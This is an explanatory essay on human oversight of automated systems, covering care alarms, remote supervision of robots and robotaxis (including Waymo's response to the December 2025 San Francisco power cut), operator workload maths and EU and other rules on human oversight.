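A carer usually means well but may want to watch more than the other person will accept. Suppose a daughter installs a camera and a fall detector in her mother's flat and controls the accounts for both. Her mother wants the camera off while she dresses. Bellotti and Edwards's principle of user control supports the mother's choice. An adult who understands the risk of lying unnoticed after a fall can decide to accept it.

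The daughter still needs to know what is being monitored. If her app reports only "no movement", she may think her mother is resting when in fact the camera is off. The app should display "camera off" without requiring the mother to explain why. The mother should also be able to turn off the camera and leave the fall detector on, since the detector may give her most of the protection while revealing much less.

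The mother and daughter could share control through a request feature like the one in Zeng and Roesner's app, which lets a person with fewer rights ask one with more for permission. The daughter would ask to see the picture, and her mother would approve or refuse. Normally, the camera would stay closed if the mother did not answer. But the two could agree beforehand that after a fall alarm, the camera opens if she does not answer within a minute, and that she can later see who watched. The detector's accuracy would then affect privacy as well as safety. If it raises two false alarms a week and the mother misses half of the prompts, the camera opens on average once a week when she has not fallen.

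The camera also captures paid care workers, whose legal position depends partly on employment law. The mother's consent doesn't cover them, and they need to know about the camera before their first shift.

Dementia makes it harder to decide who may intervene because a person's understanding can vary from day to day. A resident with dementia might switch off a fall detector without realising what it does, so a pause that ends by itself is safer than an off switch. A bathroom camera should stay off until somebody asks her again, because an unexpected restart could film her undressed. If she can no longer decide about the fall detector, someone with legal authority may have to, but she may still be able to decide about the camera. She may know that she doesn't want to be filmed in the bathroom even if she can't judge the risk of a fall.

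## Professional supervision of many devices

Staff at a monitoring centre may answer alarms from hundreds of flats, whereas a daughter who answers her mother's fall alarms watches over one. Similar centres supervise heating systems, delivery robots and driverless taxis. Staff at all these centres have training, shifts and written procedures, which a relative usually lacks, but they have little time for each device and know its surroundings mostly through its sensors.

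### From a request to handback

A device can alert staff when its software can't determine what to do. Separate monitoring software can also raise an alert, for example when the pressure in a boiler leaves its normal range, and people on the spot can phone. None of this helps if a device makes a mistake with high confidence and its readings look normal, so staff also need to check some devices without waiting for an alert or a call.

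Suppose that roadworks block the pavement in front of a delivery robot:

1. The robot stops in its fallback state and sends its position, camera pictures and a question.
2. Software places the request in a queue. A robot standing on a wheelchair ramp should come before one on a wide pavement, even if it asked later.
3. An operator opens the request and works out where the robot is and what is happening around it.
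4. She answers the question, suggests a route or takes over the steering.
5. She hands control back, the robot confirms that it is driving again, and the software records what happened.

Taking over a car remotely is much more demanding than giving it advice. If pictures and commands together take half a second to travel, a car at 50 km/h covers about seven metres before it reacts to what the operator saw. When the operator only gives advice, the car keeps steering itself and a short delay does little harm. Waymo's remote agents advise its robotaxis. According to Futurism's *Here's How Many Remote Operators Waymo Has Per Self-Driving Taxi*, they answer questions from the car's software, which can use or reject their suggestions.

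Handback can go wrong through mode confusion, in which a person is mistaken about what the automation is doing. If the operator lets go of the controls before the robot has resumed, neither is steering. The confirmation in step 5 prevents this.

What remote staff can do also depends on who is nearby:

| Devices | Typical reason for contact | What staff can do remotely | What needs someone on site |
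|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis | The car can't tell whether it may cross a junction | Answer, suggest a route or suspend the service | Moving a car that won't restart |
| Building systems | A temperature or pressure is out of range | Change a setting or shut down a pump | Finding and repairing a leak |
| Care alarms | Somebody may have fallen | Talk to her, or call a relative or an ambulance | Helping her up |
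| Delivery robots | Something blocks the path | Choose another route or steer | Lifting the robot out of a gutter |

### How many devices one operator can serve

The fan-out estimate gives an upper limit. Let N be the time a device can safely be left alone and I the time one contact takes. While the first device runs without help for N minutes, the operator has time for N / I contacts with others, so:

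devices per operator = N / I + 1

If N is 30 minutes and I is 1 minute, one operator can serve 31 devices and three operators can serve 93.

This leaves the operators without a spare minute and assumes that requests arrive evenly. Real requests cluster. If they arrive at random and some take much longer than others, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait for one operator with a large fleet:

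average wait = I × u / (1 − u)

Here u is the share of time she is busy. With one-minute contacts, the average wait is one minute if she is busy half the time, four minutes at 80 per cent and nine minutes at 90 per cent. If three operators share a queue and each is busy 80 per cent of the time, the average wait falls to about 1.1 minutes.

A shared queue doesn't help if all 93 devices send requests at once. Each of the three operators then has 31 requests and finishes the last one after about 31 minutes. If every device needs an answer within two minutes, the operators can handle only six simultaneous requests, or about 6 per cent of the fleet. This limit may matter more than the average because devices that run the same software in the same city are likely to have the same problem at the same time.

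N is also hard to know in advance. For assistants built on language models, researchers often measure the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes in half of its attempts. Zhu and Cai warn that this measure does not show how long people can safely leave the system unattended. The test tasks are comparatively clean, and a 50 per cent success rate is too low for many uses. The value of I can also be misleading, because an operator may spend most of a one-minute contact finding out where the robot is.

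### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power failure darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that they may cross, and they wait for the answer. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) gave this account of the day:

| Time | What happened |
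|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first traffic lights failed, and the cars coped |
| About 15:00 | Waymo began recalling some cars because its own buildings had lost power |
| About 17:00 | Requests rose far above normal, and answers took longer |
| About 17:55 | Waymo suspended its taxi service |
| Next day | Service resumed, except where the power was still off |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area and recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. After more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove on by itself, so at most 63 ended with someone fetching the car. Emergency workers moved two cars by hand. Waymo points out that the 1,593 stops include ordinary traffic jams, so they overstate the number of cars waiting for an agent. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* gives a different count, 63 reported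 cases of cars stopped in intersections, which could be too low because some cases may not have been reported.

Waymo told the hearing at City Hall that about 70 people are on duty at any time for its whole fleet. Futurism puts the fleet at 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 for each agent on duty. By the fan-out formula, one agent can handle that many only if each car can run unaided for at least 42 times as long as a contact takes. If a contact takes 30 seconds, each car would have to run for at least 21 minutes without help. Waymo had not disclosed how often its agents step in, so this could not be checked.

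The day's average workload doesn't explain the backlog. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. If most of these crossings happened in the six hours before the suspension, there were about 20 a minute. Even if every crossing had needed a one-minute confirmation, about 20 agents could have handled the requests had they arrived at a steady rate.

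But the requests came in what Waymo called a concentrated spike. If r requests arrive each minute and M agents each need I minutes per request, the number waiting after t minutes is:

waiting = (r − M / I) × t

If 70 agents each spent one minute per car and 100 requests arrived every minute, 300 cars would be waiting after ten minutes, and the next car to request help would wait more than four minutes. A stationary car also holds up the cars behind it. According to a commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. An agent who answers one car at a time can't see which cars to free first.

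Accounts of the cause differ. Waymo blames the volume of requests. CBS News reports that the cars lost contact with their base when the 5G mobile network failed, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) also mentions that the outage knocked out cellular networks. Both problems may have occurred. More agents would shorten a queue of requests, but a car without a connection has to be able to pull over by itself. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that Waymo's cars could have done so, and blamed regulators for requiring a 5G connection.

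Fortune (2025) reported that Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, called the incident an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo's explanation supports him. The company had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment, and began adapting them to the size of its fleet only after the outage. By the time it suspended the service, requests had been far above normal for almost an hour.

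Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in such requests. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context, so they send fewer requests. Both changes are sensible, but marking regions means that people check fewer crossings, so the software has to handle more of them correctly on its own. The 7,000 crossings are encouraging evidence that it can. However, Waymo doesn't say how many of them an agent had confirmed.

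The city also had trouble reaching Waymo. According to CBS News, officials got through only after the mayor phoned personally, and the company apologised. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, calls for federal rules that guarantee backup remote operations in a catastrophe. Koopman wants regulators to demand proof that the cars would cope with an earthquake.

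### Fading attention, borrowed judgement and too many alarms

The fan-out formula does not account for operators performing worse as a shift goes on. In the psychologist Norman Mackworth's clock test of the 1940s, volunteers had to watch a pointer for two hours and report its rare double jumps, and they missed more of them after the first half-hour. Gaube and colleagues likewise count long periods of passive monitoring among the tasks for which people are poorly suited. A centre can let software do the watching and call an operator only when something happens, but the operator then starts each case without knowing what led up to it.

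Because of automation bias, an operator who sees "no fall detected, 97 per cent" above a video tends to look for evidence that the label is right. The people in Zhang and colleagues' study who often misread rule repairs written by software had a similar problem. Employers can make this bias worse. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward staff for accepting an AI system's results quickly.

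Herrmann suggests that employees consider what they would decide before they look at the system's proposal. This should help them judge independently, but it takes time. If it lengthens a contact from one minute to two, the fan-out estimate falls from 31 devices to 16. The company would then have to pay for nearly twice as many operators or reserve this method for cases where a mistake would be serious.

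Operators also lose skills that they seldom use. If each robot needs somebody to steer it out of trouble once every 1,000 hours, an operator with 31 robots practises about once every 32 hours, or roughly once a working week. If the robots become ten times more reliable, she practises once every eight weeks, and probably on harder cases, since the robots now handle the easy ones. Her employer could restore the practice by giving her 310 robots, but if they all needed help at the same time, the last would wait more than five hours. Regular training in a simulator is a better way to maintain her skills.

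Alarm fatigue is the tendency to respond more slowly, or not at all, when most alarms are false. It can arise even with a good detector because real emergencies are rare. For example, a care home might have 40 residents in single rooms and two falls a week. If each room has a detector that catches 95 per cent of falls and gives one false alarm every ten days, staff will get 28 false alarms a week and about two real ones, so only one alarm in 16 will be for a fall.

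The home could make the detectors less sensitive. In the table, the lower setting halves the false alarms but misses more falls. The response rates are assumptions about how staff might react.

| Setting | Falls detected | False alarms a week | Alarms that staff answer promptly | Falls that get prompt help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High sensitivity | 95% | 28 | 80% | 76% |
| Lower sensitivity | 90% | 14 | 90% | 81% |

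The detector that misses more falls gets help to more people because staff still take its alarms seriously, provided they respond promptly to more than about 84 per cent of them. The manufacturer's test of the detector doesn't measure how staff respond, so the home would have to try both settings and time the responses.

Overloaded operators may not ask for relief. For *Towards Control Rooms as Human-Centered Pervasive Computing Environments*, Flegel, Poehler and colleagues interviewed nine researchers and practitioners with experience of control rooms. The head of a fire and rescue control centre said that he trains his staff to raise a hand when they have too much to do, but that this doesn't work because neither they nor the manager behind them notice when this happens.

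Flegel and colleagues propose a wearable computer that estimates each operator's mental load and stress. Software would send the next request to an operator with capacity, and pass it to another if the first didn't acknowledge it quickly. They warn that this could split up related tasks or leave some undone. The wearable would also monitor employees' bodies all day. A centre could get part of the benefit by using data it already has to redirect requests away from operators whose response times are growing. The proposal was at the concept stage, so the interviews provide better evidence of the problem than of the remedy.

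### Layers of oversight in a care home

A tired carer can't redesign a detector that gives false alarms, and the person who could redesign it may never hear them. Gaube and colleagues' 2026 framework addresses this by describing oversight as an organisation rather than a single person. It grew out of a 2025 seminar with specialists in computing, psychology, philosophy and law.

The framework separates a task layer from an oversight layer. The task layer contains the job, the AI system, any people who do the job with it, and the rules and routines around them. In the care home, the job is to help residents quickly after a fall. The detectors, residents, carers and night rota belong to the task layer.

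The oversight layer contains the people who watch over all this, with their own tools, duties and organisation. Gaube and colleagues argue that it usually needs at least three levels. Real-time oversight corrects or stops single outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight looks for patterns and changes the system or the work around it. Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts. They tried the framework on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. For fall detection, it might look like this:

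| Level | Who watches | On what evidence | How they can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The carer on duty, with a named colleague as backup | The alarm, the resident's voice, and what the carer finds in the room | Help her up, call an ambulance or cancel the alarm |
| Systemic | The nursing manager and a technician, every week | False alarms in each room, response times, and falls that staff discovered without an alarm | Move a sensor, change its sensitivity, add a night carer or ask the manufacturer to retrain the model |
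| Compliance | The officers for safety and data protection, every month and after each injury | Incident reports, access records and residents' consent | Restrict or suspend the detectors, or require changes |

Falls discovered without an alarm are the most valuable evidence in the table. A detector does not record the falls it misses, so the home has a record of them only if carers write them down.

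At every level, people follow the same loop of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding, intervening and monitoring the result. Suppose an alarm sounds for a resident's room at night. The carer calls through the loudspeaker and gets no answer. She judges that the resident may be hurt, goes to the room and finds that a duvet falling on the floor set off the alarm. She cancels it and, because this is the third such false alarm this week, reports it to the nursing manager. The technician can then adjust the sensor, since the carer doesn't have the access or the time to do so at night.

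Gaube and colleagues list conditions without which this loop can break. The relevant information must reach the overseer, who must notice it and interpret it correctly. She also needs the authority and skill to act, and an intervention must be feasible at that moment. A carer might meet every condition but the last. If she is alone on the floor and lifting another resident when the alarm sounds, she can't leave, however good the detector and her training are. The remedy is a second carer, whom only the nursing manager can provide.

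The carer both uses and oversees the detector, which the framework allows because it describes roles, not individuals. It is riskier for several people to share one role. In the hiring example, filling in the framework's template revealed that two official overseers might each leave a problem to the other. Four carers could do the same if an alarm rings on all their phones. The alarm should go to one named person first and move to the next if the first doesn't accept it within, say, 30 seconds.

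The levels also help to explain what happened during the power cut in San Francisco. Waymo's 70 agents provided real-time oversight, but the cars' requests at dark junctions were a problem for the systemic level, where somebody could suspend the service or change the rule for every car. Compliance oversight can affect an even wider area. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reported that Waymo paused freeway driving throughout the United States in November 2026, after a ban in California. It had allowed its cars on freeways in five of its 13 operating areas.

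Gaube and colleagues tested whether people could apply the template and whether it exposed gaps, but not whether it reduced harm. An organisation could fill in every box and still respond too slowly. They also acknowledge that goals can conflict with oversight, and that systems made of several interacting AI agents are even harder to understand and control. The framework is useful in practice because it makes an organisation write down a name, a source of evidence and a power to act for each risk, so an empty box is hard to overlook.

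### The work of an overseer

People can do this job badly by checking too much as well as too little. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, held four workshops with 12 people with experience grading in psychology or computer science. The participants had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system that had graded 82 exam answers, less than 15 seconds per answer.

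Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the system's. They found this inefficient and frustrating, and some felt bored or useless. One said the layout of the answers had made them fall back into old grading habits. On reflection, participants preferred to look for the system's weaknesses or check the cases that mattered most. One participant concentrated on students who might fail because of an AI mistake, and had a better experience than the rest of the group.

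The groups then designed interfaces on paper. Some of their ideas would also suit a monitoring centre:

- Two groups left out the "accept" button for single answers, because it invites people to check every one.
- All groups sorted or filtered the answers so that overseers could start with the important ones. One participant wanted to begin where the system was least confident, "where they need me most".
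- One group separated finding errors from correcting them.
- Some added reminders to take a break or to finish after a set time.

Reviewing the least confident results first is efficient, but it hides the errors a system makes with high confidence. Checking a few random cases in each batch would expose some of them. Leaving out the "accept" button works for exams because the marks can wait, but a door should stay locked until somebody approves opening it.

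Participants also wanted company. One group proposed a "Board of Shame" for sharing odd answers with other tutors. Others wanted the AI to appear as a colleague, in one case as a dancing penguin. Faas and colleagues caution that a human-like AI might make overseers more biased. A shared board seems more useful, since an operator who posts a strange alarm may learn that colleagues had the same one.

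Faas and colleagues combined these results with the SMART theory of work design, which holds that good work is stimulating, lets people master it, gives them autonomy, connects them with others and makes tolerable demands. They derived 12 design considerations from it, such as varying the cases, showing people the effect of their corrections and letting them choose how to monitor. The workshops were small, and nobody measured whether the new interfaces would catch more errors. Exam grading also has no emergencies, whereas a care-alarm operator can't choose when to answer. Her employer has to provide variety and autonomy in other ways, for example by giving her part of each shift to investigate repeated false alarms.

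A good interface helps little if people are afraid to use it. Herrmann observes that many employees will reject a system's result, such as an instruction to replace a pump, only if their organisation protects or even encourages such decisions. If an employee ignores the instruction and the pump fails, everyone can see who was responsible for ignoring it, but hardly anyone notices the waste if she replaces a sound pump. Herrmann therefore wants to keep the organisation in the loop as well as the human, and describes eight connected practices.

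Managers decide who may start which intervention and under what conditions. They prepare and encourage staff to intervene, and discuss what happened with them afterwards. They inform outsiders who may be affected, and they watch for new laws, contracts or technology that change what is allowed. They evaluate the interventions, including whether the automation resumes too early or too late. They make sure that repeated interventions lead to a change in the system, and they adapt the work itself, for example by advising staff to form an opinion first.

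Informing outsiders matters most for remote supervision. In one of Herrmann's examples, a smart home raises an alarm and the owner overrides it. The security service must be able to verify that the override came from a resident, because a burglar could also try to cancel the alarm. In the care home, the night carer needs to know that her colleague paused a detector at nine, and when it will start again. Herrmann's practices are plausible, but he derives them by argument and offers no data on whether organisations that follow them have fewer accidents.

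### Measuring whether oversight works

Counting the alarms that staff answered doesn't show that they prevented anything. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on the seminar behind the framework, suggests measuring how well overseers detect and override errors, whether they follow the agreed procedures, and how the results change over time. It also recommends comparing different oversight designs and combining figures with interviews.

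Suppose that delivery robots make 1,000 decisions about crossing a street, 50 of them wrong, and that remote staff can veto each one:

| | Wrong decision | Right decision |
|---|---|---|
| Staff intervened | 40 | 38 |
| Staff let it stand | 10 | 912 |

Staff caught 80 per cent of the errors and interfered with 4 per cent of the correct decisions. Almost half of the 78 interventions were still unnecessary, because correct decisions were far more common than errors. An organisation could catch 100 per cent of errors by stopping every robot, so that rate alone does not show how well staff supervise them.

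In practice, nobody knows the figure of 10, because it counts the errors that staff overlooked. A second team could review a random sample of the decisions that staff let stand, but a sample of 200 would contain only about two errors on average, which gives a rough estimate at best. Staged errors are more efficient because the organisers know how many there are. In a care home, staff should know that tests take place, and a test must never keep a carer away from a real fall.

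An average delay can hide a few very long waits. If 95 requests take 20 seconds each and five take ten minutes each, the average is only 49 seconds. Those five may include a robot in the middle of a road, so an organisation should also report the slowest 5 per cent and the longest wait. It should measure each delay from when the problem begins, rather than when an operator opens the request, until the device or person is safe.

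Workload includes the number of requests, the share of time operators are busy and the length of the worst peak. Interviews can reveal boredom and frustration, but operators may not notice they are overloaded. Managers should therefore also check whether responses slow down or errors increase late in a shift.

Harm avoided brings these measures together. Let k be the number of errors that staff correct in time, f the number of unnecessary interventions, H and F the average harm that each causes, and S the cost of the staff:

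net benefit = kH − fF − S

If an uncorrected crossing error costs an average of €200, an unnecessary stop costs €20 and all 40 corrections arrive in time, the benefit before staff costs is €7,240. If ten of them arrive too late, the benefit falls to €5,240, although the staff noticed as many errors. Money is a poor measure of injuries, so a care home might instead count the minutes that residents spend on the floor. The home could introduce a new alarm procedure on one floor at a time and compare the floors to find out how much of the improvement is due to oversight.

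Outsiders need some of these figures too. At a hearing on 9 January 2026, Waymo's representative declined to tell the commission how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later, Waymo published the number of stops but reserved the right to keep such data confidential in future. It gave no figure for how long cars had waited for an agent, which is the best measure of whether its remote assistance kept up with demand.

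A drill can show how a centre would cope with a blackout, which data from ordinary days can't. The operator of a fleet could simulate a request from every vehicle in one district, cut the connection to a tenth of them, and record how long the last vehicle waits for a response and how soon someone changes the rule for all of them. The operator should also have a city official try to reach the company by phone during the drill.

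## What the law requires of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 will require effective human oversight of the AI systems it classes as high-risk. It divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system and markets it under its own name, and the deployer, usually a company or public body that uses it.

### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse, according to the current legal text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page.

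Suppose that warehouse workers wear wristbands, and software rates their pace from their movements. The shift manager oversees the ratings. The provider must supply the system in a way that enables her to do five things:

1. Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults. She needs to know, for example, that it rates a worker as idle while he explains a task to a new colleague.
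2. Remain aware of automation bias, which also affects staff in monitoring centres.
3. Interpret the output correctly. A score of 60 might mean 60 per cent of the average pace, or faster than 60 per cent of the workers.
4. Decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output. She might cancel a warning that the software has sent to a worker.
5. Intervene in the system, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Halting the ratings is harmless, but if the same software directs the warehouse's robots, the provider has to plan how they come to rest.

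The provider has to enable all this only "as appropriate and proportionate", and nothing in the list requires the manager to succeed. The difference between enabling oversight and achieving it is greatest for automation bias, because a reminder on the screen may make her aware of the bias, but she can still accept a wrong rating.

A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, in which a system recognises people without their active involvement, for example by comparing faces in a station with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each of them wrongly accepts one false match in ten and they judge independently, both accept one in a hundred. If the second person simply copies the first half of the time, the share of false matches that pass is:

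0.1 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.055

That is about one in 18, so the deployer should hide the first verdict from the second person. The rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match can do particularly serious harm in these areas.

### What the deployer must add

A stop button is of little use if nobody on shift has the authority to press it. The European Commission's *Article 26* therefore requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

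| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Builds in oversight measures where technically feasible, and identifies others for the deployer to carry out | Assigns overseers and, in a workplace, informs the affected workers and their representatives |
| During use | Collects and reviews experience with the system | Follows the instructions, monitors the system and keeps its logs for at least six months |
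| When a risk appears | Corrects the system | Suspends its use and informs the provider or distributor, and the authorities |

The 2019 fire at Notre-Dame cathedral in Paris shows why the duties of providers and deployers both matter, although its alarm was not an AI system. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller et al., 2025) describes how the alarm sent the monitoring office the word "fire" without the exact location. The employee on duty was alone and in his third day on the job. He had to phone a guard to check the attic, a six-minute climb, and the guard went up into the wrong building. More than half an hour passed before anyone called the fire brigade. If a high-risk AI system had raised the alarm, the vague message would have fallen under the provider's duties in Article 14, and the employee's lack of training and support under the deployer's duties in Article 26.

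Article 26 sets no maximum response time and no limit on how many systems one person may oversee, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A centre where three operators serve 93 devices might therefore satisfy the article's wording, even though simultaneous requests could overwhelm the operators.

### From a power grid to a thermostat

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as managing workers. Annex I lists EU laws on products such as lifts and medical devices, and an AI system is high-risk if it is one of these products, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an independent check before sale.

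| System | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Software that rates workers from wristband data | Yes, under Annex III | It monitors and evaluates people at work |
| AI that disconnects part of a power grid to prevent a dangerous overload | Yes, under Annex III | It is a safety component in the supply of electricity |
| AI that forecasts demand so that the grid wastes less energy | Usually not | Its purpose is efficiency |
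| A wearable that detects dangerous heart rhythms | Usually, under Annex I | It is a medical device that needs an independent check |
| A learning thermostat in a home | Usually not | Its purpose is comfort and lower bills |

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, includes the new definition of a safety component. A component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. A thermostat that fails in winter could endanger a frail resident, so it might meet the second condition. It still wouldn't be high-risk under Annex I unless the product needed an independent check, which most thermostats don't. AI that shuts off a gas boiler to prevent an explosion is different because its purpose is safety and gas appliances do need such a check. Since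 providers define a system's purpose, they have a reason to describe a borderline product as a convenience.

People who use AI for purely personal activities are not deployers. If a daughter buys a heart monitor for her mother, the manufacturer still has to make oversight possible, but the daughter doesn't have to keep logs or complete training. A care home that provides the same monitor has all the duties in Article 26. The holder of a family's heating account has no duties under that article towards a partner or guest. A family that uses software to rate its nanny is harder to classify, because the home is also her workplace.

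Some workplace AI systems are illegal no matter how well people oversee them. Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons.

### The dates after the 2026 amendment

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 applies yet. The Annex III duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them a few days beforehand. The two articles will now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I. The regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates.

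Many systems will remain exempt for longer. Systems that were on the market before these dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly. The exemption applies to a whole type and model, so a manufacturer that lawfully sells one heart monitor before August 2028 can keep selling identical ones without meeting Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030. For connected devices, the exemption will depend largely on which software updates count as a significant change.

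The European Union also weakened companies' general duty to ensure that their staff know enough about AI. Companies now only have to take measures to support that knowledge. The separate requirement to train overseers of high-risk systems remains.

### Autonomous machines

The amendment also removed machinery from the part of Annex I where Article 14 applies directly. The Commission must add corresponding requirements for high-risk AI to the EU's Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The provisions they must reflect include Article 14 but not Article 26. Factory robots should therefore be built so that people can oversee them, but Article 26's duty to assign a competent overseer may not apply. General workplace safety law still requires employers to train the people who use machines.

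The Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, has its own rules for autonomous mobile machines. Where relevant, such a machine must have a supervisory function that sends information to a remote supervisor and alerts her to danger. The function may only let her stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. She may take these actions only when she can see the machine's surroundings, directly or through cameras, and its protective devices are working. The machine must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive.

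This rule is stricter than Article 14 because it limits the supervisor's power as well as guaranteeing it. For example, a supervisor can't send a warehouse robot down an aisle they can't see. Under the rule, a network failure could also halt every robot in the building, so each needs a safe place to stop. Most machines must also have an emergency stop, which manufacturers may not use as a substitute for other protection. Robot vacuum cleaners generally fall outside the regulation because it excludes most household appliances.

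### Couriers managed by an app

A courier's phone records her location, shows her job offers and may supply the data a platform uses to suspend her account. The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 covers people who work through such platforms, including the self-employed. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to transpose it into national law.

The directive requires a person to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Article 14 is weaker on this point, because it only requires that someone be able to override the system. The directive also requires platforms to evaluate the effects of their automated decisions at least every two years and to involve workers' representatives in the evaluation. A courier can ask for an explanation and a review of a serious decision, and the platform has to reply within two weeks.

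The directive also protects overseers from dismissal or other punishment for doing their job, including when they override the software. This addresses Herrmann's concern that employees reject a system's result only if their organisation protects such decisions. Articles 14 and 26 give no comparable protection to a shift manager in an ordinary warehouse.

### When a human exempts a decision from the rules

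The AI Act requires human oversight in addition to its other requirements for a system. Under data protection law, by contrast, a person's involvement can determine whether a rule applies at all. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that significantly affect them and are made by software alone. A company can avoid this rule by having an employee make the final decision.

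In 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union limited this option in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. As Chiodo and colleagues explain, an employee who looks only at the score does a job that software could easily do. The same reasoning could apply to a manager who disciplines workers solely because of their wristband scores.

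The United Kingdom kept its version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, but relaxed this rule in its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now make most significant decisions by software alone if they inform the person affected and let them object, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The stricter limits apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. A decision counts as automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement".

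California's privacy regulations define human involvement more precisely than Article 14. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, must review it along with other relevant information, and must have the authority to change the decision. If she meets all three conditions, the rules on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from January 2027, don't apply. This exemption gives companies a reason to appoint a reviewer who meets the conditions only formally. A regulator would have to check how long she spends on each case and how often she changes the result.

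### Standards that are still missing

Technical standards are supposed to turn "effective" oversight into requirements that providers can implement and inspectors can check. Authorities presume that a provider who follows an EU-recognised standard meets the corresponding part of the Act. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting a standard that covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and the delay in this work was a main reason for postponing the duties. Meanwhile, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published guidance on Article 14, the *Human oversight guideline*.

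A standard can easily specify the size of a stop button. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) point out in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that it is much harder to specify when oversight is effective or when someone recognises her own automation bias, and they expect procedures for testing compliance to be complex. A standard could require tests with staged errors, which measure overseers' performance instead of their awareness, but it would still have to set a pass mark. Correcting 80 per cent of errors might be good enough for pace ratings but not for heart alarms.

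### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green's 2022 paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* surveys 41 policies that restrict decisions made by software alone, emphasise human discretion, or require meaningful human input. According to Green, the evidence suggests that people can't do what these policies expect of them, so the policies give false reassurance and make it easier for agencies to adopt flawed systems. When something goes wrong, the agency and its supplier can blame the employee who was supposed to catch the error.

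Green instead proposed institutional review before deployment. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the task and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the system only after democratic approval. Some American cities already require such approval for surveillance technology.

Other researchers have answered parts of this argument without refuting it. Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue, in a legal article cited by Chiodo and colleagues, that even a person who can only approve or stop a result may provide crucial protection as a gatekeeper. Sterz and colleagues say that effective oversight requires overseers to understand the system, have the self-control to act on their judgement, have the power to intervene, and intend what the oversight is meant to achieve. On this view, oversight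 fails when an organisation doesn't meet these conditions, not because people in general are incapable of it.

Gaube and colleagues accept that oversight may sometimes be humanly impossible. They propose spreading it over several layers and documenting who can do what, but they leave open what should happen where it remains infeasible. Green proposes not deploying the system in such cases. This proposal also fits well with the four conditions, since an agency could be required to show beforehand that its overseers meet them. Article 14 requires providers to plan for oversight before they sell a system, but it doesn't explicitly require a trial with real overseers.

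### How much a person can change

Chiodo and colleagues use the theory of computation to describe how much influence a person has. They model the software as a machine that can query an "oracle", an outside source of answers, and the person as that oracle. Let x be the input, T the software's calculation and f the person's judgement.

| Arrangement | What determines the result | Example with a route planner |
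|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | T(x), or nothing if the person stops it | The driver accepts or ignores a single route |
| Endpoint action | f(T(x)) | The driver chooses among several routes |
| Involved interaction | T and f take turns | The planner asks who is travelling and why, and may end up suggesting the train |

A question counts only if different answers can lead to different results, and the option to stop doesn't count. So an assistant that asks a resident whether she is cold and then ignores her reply is no better than one that never asks.

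The theory has limits as a guide to design. A person can answer a fixed series of 20 yes-or-no questions but can't read through all 2²⁰ combinations of answers (more than a million) to choose one, even though the two tasks are mathematically equivalent.

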